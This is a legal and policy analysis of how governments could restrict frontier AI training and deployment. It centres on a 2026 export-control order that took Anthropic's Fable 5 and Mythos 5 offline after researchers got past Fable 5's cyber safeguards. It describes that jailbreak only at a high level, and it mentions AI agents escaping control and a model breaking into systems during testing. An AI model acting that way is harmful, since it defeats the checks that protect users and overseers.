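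A ceiling on training compute for every kind of AI looks more like the bookstore case, while a ceiling for language models alone looks more like the ink tax, especially as it would apply to only a handful of companies. The government could answer that it chose those companies because their work is dangerous, not because of what their models output. That seems a good answer if training above the threshold really is more dangerous.

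### Whether code and weights are speech

The idea that code is speech comes from a dispute over export rules that treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a license. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges sided with him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and that it is still protected speech even though it can also run a machine. The dissenting judge thought that most people want encryption code for what it does, so exporting it is conduct rather than speech.

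The opinion no longer has legal force. In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case, as EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* records, and withdrew the ruling, but the larger panel never decided the case. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It concerned a law professor who wanted to put encryption code on his website. The judges again held that the First Amendment protects source code, but they called for intermediate scrutiny, which lets a court consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons and requires the government to show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but upheld an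 order against posting it.

Source code therefore has some protection, at least where people use it to exchange ideas. Nobody knows whether model weights do. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they don't, because they are instructions to a machine, written as billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech, any more than robbing a bank becomes protected speech by showing people how to do it.

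In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) replies that a digital image is also unreadable until a machine decodes it. He argues that a language model is a compressed representation of speech, and that the people who choose its training data exercise the same kind of judgment as an editor. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, and Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny.

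His best evidence is China, where officials review training data to ensure that models express approved ideas. An American law that told labs which texts to leave out would deserve strict scrutiny for the same reason. A limit on the number of arithmetic operations is different, because it applies equally to a model trained on Fox News and one trained on MSNBC. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes a middle position. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which they compare to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, though the Ninth Circuit expressly left that question open.

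Rozenshtein concedes that even if weights aren't speech, people may have a right to use the model, just as the government could not ban a video game because its code is unreadable. Whether a chatbot's answers count as speech is also unsettled. According to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), the first court to face the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to say they do, and the case settled. Lyons thinks the First Amendment protects many chatbot answers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) and *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) reach the same conclusion, the latter despite the harms it documents. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot answers, since neither its maker nor its user thought of the words.

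The Court also protects listeners, which helps Lyons's side. But a listener's right to access existing chatbots would be a much stronger argument against an order to switch one off than against a halt to training.

### Licenses, and the hydrogen bomb article

Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a decision within a short fixed time and prompt review by a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor. The export rules challenged in *Bernstein* let officials refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

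If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing office that could deny an application by not answering it would fail that test. Mark and Scher think Congress could design one that passed, with clear criteria and quick decisions. They worry more about an outright moratorium, which they think a court might treat as a ban on publication. But the Ninth Circuit, following the Supreme Court, pointed out that a government may sometimes ban a whole manner of speaking even when it may not let officials grant exceptions at their discretion. A flat limit on compute could therefore be legally safer than a license, provided it limits what labs build without restricting what researchers write.

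A law that made AI research secret would be the hardest to defend. The nearest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together largely from unclassified sources. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment anybody produces it, and lets the government ask a court to stop its release. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war, in which people would lose their lives and, with them, the freedom to publish.

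About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so other courts don't have to follow it.

Supporters of a halt may like the judge's reasoning, because he treated an irreversible loss as worse than a temporary one. But everyone in his courtroom knew how destructive a hydrogen bomb is. Mark and Scher observed in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. The break-ins of 2026 were real harms, which helps the government under the test in *Junger*, but they do not show that publishing a particular training method would surely cause irreparable damage.

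The government has less to prove when it is not trying to stop a publication. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban Americans from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect this precedent to help a law against models that assist with biological weapons more than a law against loss of control, a danger some judges may find too abstract.

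### Vague crimes

The U.S. Constitution's due process clauses limit criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for offenders whose earlier crimes posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did.

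A limit on training compute gives developers fair warning, because engineers can count operations in advance. Developers get much less warning if they can be imprisoned for building something that "can easily be modified" to match human ability, as the bill by Sanders and Casar puts it, because they may not learn what others can turn a model into until it exists. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by punishing only people who knew what they were building. Courts also accept vaguer language in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law.

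xAI has already brought this objection against a state. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination, complaining that the law left terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" undefined, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The company also claims that the law forces it to change what its chatbot says. It sued California too, over a duty to disclose training data. A federal judge refused in March to block that law but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end, LawAI reports. Disclosure is a much smaller burden than a halt, so the appeal in that case may be an early sign of how judges will treat larger ones.

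Due process gives companies little protection against a clear ban. Since the late 1930s, the Supreme Court has not treated running a business as a right that needs special protection. Procedure matters more under a licensing system. If a statute entitles any lab that meets listed conditions to a license, officials cannot refuse or revoke one without notice and a fair chance to object. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to specify what a lab is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

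### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property. A halt might cost the leading labs hundreds of billions of dollars, but the U.S. Supreme Court has usually refused to treat a ban on a harmful business as a taking.

In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer lost most of the value of his brewery when Kansas prohibited alcohol, and the state owed him nothing. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the federal government owed nothing to traders who could no longer sell artifacts made with eagle feathers, because they could still keep the artifacts. Since 1992, the Court has said that the government must normally pay when a rule destroys all the value of a piece of land. But it added that owners of commercial goods should expect that a new rule might make their goods worthless.

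Courts decide most cases between these by weighing the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the kind of interference. A lab stopped from training could still sell access to its existing models and run them on its chips, so it would probably lose its case.

Seizure is different because the government generally has to pay for property it takes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for crops it required them to hand over. A law that confiscated chips or weights would probably require payment too. A law that made labs reveal their training methods to rivals might also require it, because the Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

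American law is thus close to Nozick's example of a manufacturer with a dangerous process, whose neighbors do not have to compensate him. Congress could still choose to pay, if only to reduce opposition.

### What an agency may do without Congress

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about enforcing that limit. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention barred landlords from evicting tenants, relying on a 1944 law about preventing the spread of disease. The Court ended the ban in 2021. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance, a rule called the major questions doctrine. In 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

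A halt to frontier training would almost certainly count as a major question. If the Federal Trade Commission ordered one under its power to stop unfair business practices, it would probably lose in court. Congress has given the president more explicit powers over exports and emergencies, but those powers also have limits.

Congress can solve most of this by passing a law. It may also let an agency set the details, such as a threshold that changes over time, as long as it supplies a principle to guide the choice. The Court confirmed this in 2025, when it upheld the system that pays for rural telephone service. Mark and Scher worry more about speed, since agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, and AI may have advanced by then.

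### The right to compute

Some states have tried to protect AI developers in advance. In 2025 Montana became the first place in the world to enact a "right to compute", according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which welcomes the law. Lawmakers elsewhere, including in New Hampshire, have considered similar measures.

Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is strict scrutiny, which federal courts reserve for fundamental rights and a few other cases. Under federal law, an ordinary limit on owning or using computers needs only a rational basis, so the statute sets a much higher standard.

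It binds Montana's own government. A state agency that tried to limit the size of data centers would have to meet the test, and it might, since BillTrack50 gives public safety as an example of a compelling interest. The words "for lawful purposes" could also weaken the right. If the legislature made a kind of AI training illegal, the state could argue that nobody was doing it for a lawful purpose.

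A later legislature could also repeal the act or make an exception to it. Perhaps to guard against that, Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) ties the right to the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. But legislators cannot add to a constitution by writing findings, and only Montana's courts could confirm that the constitution contains the right.

None of this would prevent a federal halt. Under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, a valid act of Congress overrides conflicting state law, including state constitutions, and Montana's act doesn't claim to preempt federal law, according to BillTrack50. Montana could refuse to help enforce a halt, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1990s that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program. Federal inspectors would then have to visit Montana's data centers themselves.

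### Europe

European law protects research and business more explicitly than American law does, but it also lets governments limit them more openly. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the European Union's institutions, and binds member states when they carry out EU law. Article 13 says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and Article 16 recognizes the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, the Union may limit either. A court would ask, in order:

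1. Does the limit have a clear basis in law, and does it leave the core of the freedom intact?
2. Does it pursue an aim of general interest, or protect other people's rights?
3. Is it capable of achieving that aim?
4. Would a milder measure achieve the aim equally well?
5. Is the burden out of proportion to the benefit?

The record of voluntary restraint would be evidence on the fourth question. A company could argue that mandatory testing, or its own pauses, would protect the public just as well. The Commission could answer that OpenAI had another escape within weeks of its August pause. The length of a halt would matter too. A permanent ban on superintelligence would end a whole line of research, and so come closer to infringing the core of Article 13 than a six-month pause on the largest training runs, which would leave most research untouched.

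The freedom to conduct a business is one of the Charter's weaker rights. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights share short extracts with its competitors and charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the experts the Commission consulted had not found an immediate risk to people. The court said regulators did not have to wait for proof but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Opponents of an AI shutdown could argue that extinction is such a risk, but it would be harder to argue this about AI agents escaping control.

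National constitutions add their own rules. Germany's constitution protects science in stronger terms than the Charter does, but the German Constitutional Court still upheld tight controls on genetically modified crops in 2010, partly because nobody yet knew their long-term effects.

No European court has reviewed a limit on AI training, but the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission some of the powers needed for a halt. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, require their developers to reduce serious risks and, where necessary, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

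These powers mostly concern the supply of models. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. EU officials could keep a finished model away from Europeans much more easily than they could stop a company from training it, particularly if the training takes place in California.

Developers also have a weaker free speech claim in Europe. One argument is that a company expresses itself by deciding what its chatbot may say. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this argument very American and says one can reasonably deny that such decisions express anything.

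### Cloning and gain-of-function research

Democracies have stopped research before. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many governments banned human reproductive cloning. In 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous or more contagious to study them.

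| | British ban on reproductive cloning | California's ban | U.S. gain-of-function pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Criminal statute of 2001, with up to 10 years in prison | State statute of 1997 | Executive decision to withhold new federal funds, October 2014 |
| What it stopped | Placing a cloned embryo in a woman | Cloning a whole human being | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious |
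| Exceptions | Licensed research on cloned embryos | Research that stopped short of a birth | Projects urgently needed for public health or national security |
| Ending | A 2008 act replaced it and kept the prohibition | It was due to expire after five years; lawmakers made it permanent in 2002 | The government lifted it in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals one by one |

In November 2001 a British judge ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, and in under three weeks Parliament passed a statute to close the gap. In the United States, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, but Congress never passed a ban because members who opposed cloned babies disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for research. The Food and Drug Administration announced in 1998 that it already had authority over human cloning, but no court has tested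 that claim.

The British cloning ban was easy to write because it forbade one physical act, placing the embryo in a womb, and scientists could still study the steps before it. AI development has no neat equivalent. Deployment comes closest, but a model can break into other companies' systems while it is still being tested. Cloning bans also had few opponents, since hardly anyone wanted to clone a baby. The EU Charter forbids reproductive cloning in Article 3 and protects research in Article 13.

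The gain-of-function pause avoided most constitutional questions, because the government may generally choose which research it pays for. It also restricted much less research than the word "moratorium" suggests. Officials stopped 21 projects, then let 10 of them resume as exceptions. Researchers who already had their grants were only asked to stop voluntarily, as were privately funded laboratories. Nearly all frontier AI is also privately funded.

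## When the executive orders a system switched off: the Fable 5 case

Officials paused gain-of-function research mostly by withholding public money. In June 2026 the Trump administration used a much stronger power against a private company, Anthropic, whose two newest models went offline worldwide within hours. The case shows what an American government did once it decided that an AI system was too dangerous to leave running, although the shutdown was not the halt to training that most campaigners want.

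### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for defensive cybersecurity work. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before the launch, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

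Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a license before any "foreign person" anywhere could use either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

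The order did not bar Americans from using the model. But export law counts almost anyone who is not a U.S. citizen or permanent resident as a foreign person, so the order covered a French student in Ohio as well as a bank in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and a willful breach of the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, so it cut off all users. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Breaking Defense (2026) that he was using the model at five o'clock and had lost access by eight.

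Lutnick may have wanted the model withdrawn entirely. When Amodei told him that the order meant the model could not be out at all, he replied "That's the point", according to a post by the reporter Amrith Ramkumar that Backlist reproduces. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a more charitable reading, in which officials with a safety concern used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available. The two accounts could both be true, because an official who wanted a model switched off and had no law that directly allowed it might well have used export control, which is aimed at foreign access.

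On 26 June Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5, allowing a list of companies and government agencies to use it again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, which makes sense, since the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

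### What officials feared and what Anthropic disputed

The government never set out its case in one document. David Sacks gave the fullest version, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and he described the result as a working cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might copy the model through "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers.

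Anthropic's own description of its models makes the fear easier to understand. The company says Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only filters stop people from using those abilities through Fable 5. An official who learned that somebody had bypassed the filters once could reasonably worry that somebody else would soon do it with worse results.

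Anthropic replied that this weakness was trivial. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company later conceded that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a fact missing from its first statement. But it said that every model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

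Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it had some outside support. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the department thought the old ones justified a shutdown.

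Sacks says Anthropic refused a government request before the order came, but neither of Anthropic's statements mentions the request. That leaves a large gap in the record, because the government behaved much better if it asked before ordering than if it simply sent the letter.

### Clear authority

Even a government that is right about a danger can use its power badly. The rule of law requires officials to follow rules that people could have known beforehand and to let someone independent check what they did. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about this, including which laws he relied on, what evidence he had and what would persuade him to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

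One of the two legal grounds Lutnick had cited was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to a summary in Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), Koren, Kurland and Mehta considered this use of the act unprecedented in *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic’s Latest Models*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and noted that Commerce had no regulation applying that section to AI models. They thought Commerce would most likely withdraw the order after negotiations, which it did.

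The other ground was a rule against exports that help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for an order against all foreigners. The rule does let the Commerce Department send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. It has used such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

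Export law also has to cover what Anthropic's customers were doing. There are three things that Commerce might have been controlling:

1. The model's weights. These are the clearest case of a technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them.
2. Dangerous answers. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so a few answers might count as exports. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and identified no such answers.
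3. Any use of the model. Commerce needed this reading to justify its order, and it is the hardest to defend. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it.

In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover them. Commerce could answer that remote access to a model is nearly as good as possessing it, because users can distill the model. Yet the department's rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

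Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, said the order's legal backing looked "novel and uncertain", though a court might still have accepted it.

### Notice, reasons and evidence

Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. Such short notice can be fair when the rules are known in advance, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant the same afternoon because there are rats in the kitchen. But no published rule specified how resistant to misuse a model had to be. Officials had also examined Fable 5 before its launch, so Anthropic had some reason to think it could go ahead. If, as Sacks says, the government had already asked the company to fix or withdraw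 the model, that request would have served as a warning and made the short notice fairer.

The government explained its reasons for the order poorly. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence use and did not mention cybersecurity, while officials talked to reporters about defeated safeguards and China. *Lawmakers demand answers* (Duncan, 2026) reports that six days later the government had still given no official explanation. A developer can't fix a problem if it doesn't know what the government objects to. A judge would also have had to review a stated reason that was probably not the officials' real one.

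The government could justify keeping the details of a way around safeguards from the public, since publishing them could help attackers or expose intelligence sources. Those reasons hardly explain why Lutnick left the details out of a letter to the company that had to repair the fault.

Anthropic says it had only verbal evidence at first. It was able to dispute the evidence later, when it went through Amazon's report with officials, but by then it had shut the models down, and the talks were private and with the department that had issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. The assessment behind this order is not public, so outsiders can't tell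 what it found or whether it came before the letter. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

### Proportionality

An order is proportionate if it can achieve its aim, no milder order would do as well, and its benefits outweigh its harms. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. A model that runs on one company's servers has one, and both models were off by midnight. The argument is stronger against controls on open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Still, if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, the shutdown deprived attackers of very little.

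Commerce could have issued a milder order. It could have given Anthropic a week to fix the weakness, or required it to send every cybersecurity request to an older model in the meantime, as Fable 5 already did with requests it blocked. It could also have named the countries it was worried about. Rozenshtein noticed that, by including Anthropic's foreign staff, the order risked locking out some of the researchers needed for the repair.

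The treatment of Mythos 5 is even harder to justify. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 had few of those safeguards, and its users were organizations Anthropic had chosen because it trusted them with the dangerous abilities. Officials may have had some other worry about foreigners among those users, but if so, they never explained it, and two weeks later they restored access for a list of similar organizations.

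The government's best answer is that it could not know on 12 June how bad the weakness was. If the first report of a fault might mean attacks on hospitals or power grids, it may be sensible to switch everything off for a few days while engineers investigate. That is a good argument for a brief shutdown, but it weakens with every day that officials could have used to narrow the order, and Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks.

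Anthropic also objects that the standard applied is disproportionate. It does not think any developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse, so it argues that recalling models over one narrow workaround would "essentially halt all new model deployments". People who want a halt may not mind that, but a legislature should choose such a policy openly, rather than a department arriving at it by accident while dealing with one product.

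### Equal treatment and the "supply-chain risk" label

According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cybersecurity abilities. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claims, a customer might wonder why it stayed online. Commerce could have explained in one sentence of its letter that Fable 5 had a more powerful model behind its filters, so defeating them was more dangerous. That would have been a reasonable ground for treating the companies differently.

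Without that sentence, many people looked for a less respectable explanation. In February the Pentagon had announced that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created to keep out suppliers through which a foreign adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Nobody had accused Anthropic of that, but the company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

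Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense that even if the security concern was legitimate, the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta" against Anthropic and Amodei. He added that companies now in the government's favor would notice how suddenly it could damage their business too.

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked it, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public disagreement. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different statute. Both rulings were interim, and Anthropic was still fighting the designation when Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June.

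None of this proves that Lutnick acted from spite. A different department issued the June order, Amazon's finding was real, and officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would probably not have let it resume business after 18 days. But there is reason to fear arbitrary power even without proof of a bad motive. Because the government published no standard and gave no reason, nobody could tell whether it was acting for safety or out of spite, and an honest official could not have shown that the motive was safety.

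### Appeal and time limit

Anthropic never asked a court to overturn the June order. It chose to cooperate, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Cooperating was probably the quickest way to get its models back. Anthropic also had limited grounds to sue, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. It would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Commerce's own rules let companies appeal many of the export bureau's actions, but only to the under secretary who runs the bureau.

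One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued in Washington on 23 June after losing access to the models. It argued, among other things, that using a model is not an export. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may see nothing left to decide. A government that withdraws each order before a court can review it could keep using the same doubtful power for years.

The order had no end date either. The 2018 act refers to "interim" controls, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", and he did not say what Anthropic had to do to end it. His letter of 30 June only partly resolved this. It listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, he also reserved the right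 to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The firm notes that the exact terms are undisclosed and that the letter guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal before the controls return.

Anthropic can sell its models again, but it knows that an official may stop it if he decides it has broken terms the public can't read. On Pettit's view of freedom, that power matters as much as the shutdown did.

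### What Executive Order 14409 says

The letter departed from the voluntary system that President Trump had set up ten days earlier, on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The order also gave security officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

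Lutnick's letter did not strictly break this promise. An executive order tells agencies how to use their powers, and declaring that this one creates no license does not repeal the licensing powers Congress gave Commerce in 2018. Companies usually cannot enforce such an order in court, and a president can revoke one at any time. But a developer who read the order on 2 June would have concluded that releasing a model required no permission, which was no longer true by 12 June.

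Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gave the new order as one reason to doubt that the controls would survive a challenge, since officials had presumably not finished the tests when Lutnick acted. Finishing them would give officials a common standard, which they lacked in June. With classified tests, though, developers could not tell in advance whether a model crosses the threshold unless officials shared the details in confidence, and the public could not check whether officials apply it equally to every company.

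### The GPT-5.6 request

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI gave its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI, which was under no order to restrict access, called the limit a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider release within weeks.

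Most requests that officials make of companies are harmless. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered when such requests become coercion. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018, brought up violations of insurance law, and let them know that she would be less interested in pursuing these if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company, but may not use threats against it to punish or suppress someone else's speech.

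Courts look at four things in particular to tell persuasion from a threat.

| What courts consider | Vullo, as the NRA told it | The GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | A private offer of leniency | Reports describe a request |
| Power over the company | She could investigate and fine insurers | Commerce had just claimed the power to license access to a frontier model |
| How the company took it | Lloyd's agreed to cut its ties with gun groups | OpenAI complied and presented the limit as cooperation |
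| Mention of consequences | Fewer prosecutions if Lloyd's went along | None reported, but a competitor's model was offline |

This is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI may have agreed with the request, since it had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking, and a staged release costs a company much less than a recall. It probably could not win a case like the NRA's, because the government was apparently trying to prevent cyberattacks, not to silence anyone. But a limit can be involuntary without being unconstitutional. If OpenAI accepted this one mainly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, the government got the same result as an order would have brought, without having to justify one.

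Kessler came close to admitting this in July. When Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government had the authority to make the next lab come forward "voluntarily", Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the procedure in the June executive order. Spencer Fane concludes that orders like the 12 June one make the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

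A warning can be proper. A fire inspector who says "clear that exit or I will close the building" is threatening to do something the law plainly lets him do, and the owner can go to court if he does it. Kessler's warning relied on a power that no court had confirmed and that his department had used once. A lab that doubts the power can test it only by refusing the request, losing its model and then suing, which Anthropic had just decided was not worth the trouble.

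## Writing a restriction: scope, threshold, duration and penalty

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no published standard, end date or right of appeal to an independent body. Congress could put all three into a statute, but it would have to choose definitions, numbers and dates. A small change to any of them can determine whether the law restricts only a dozen companies or everyone who adapts a chatbot at home.

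The main example so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September with a one-page summary. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The Standard reports that the bills went to the Senate commerce committee and the House oversight committee, and that neither has become law. Both will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, wants the new Democratic majority to take up the ban on its first day. But Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house.

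Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced products if they admit they are losing control. Casar complained in a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Some people inside the companies agree. According to the Los Angeles Times, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, told the sponsors that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games".

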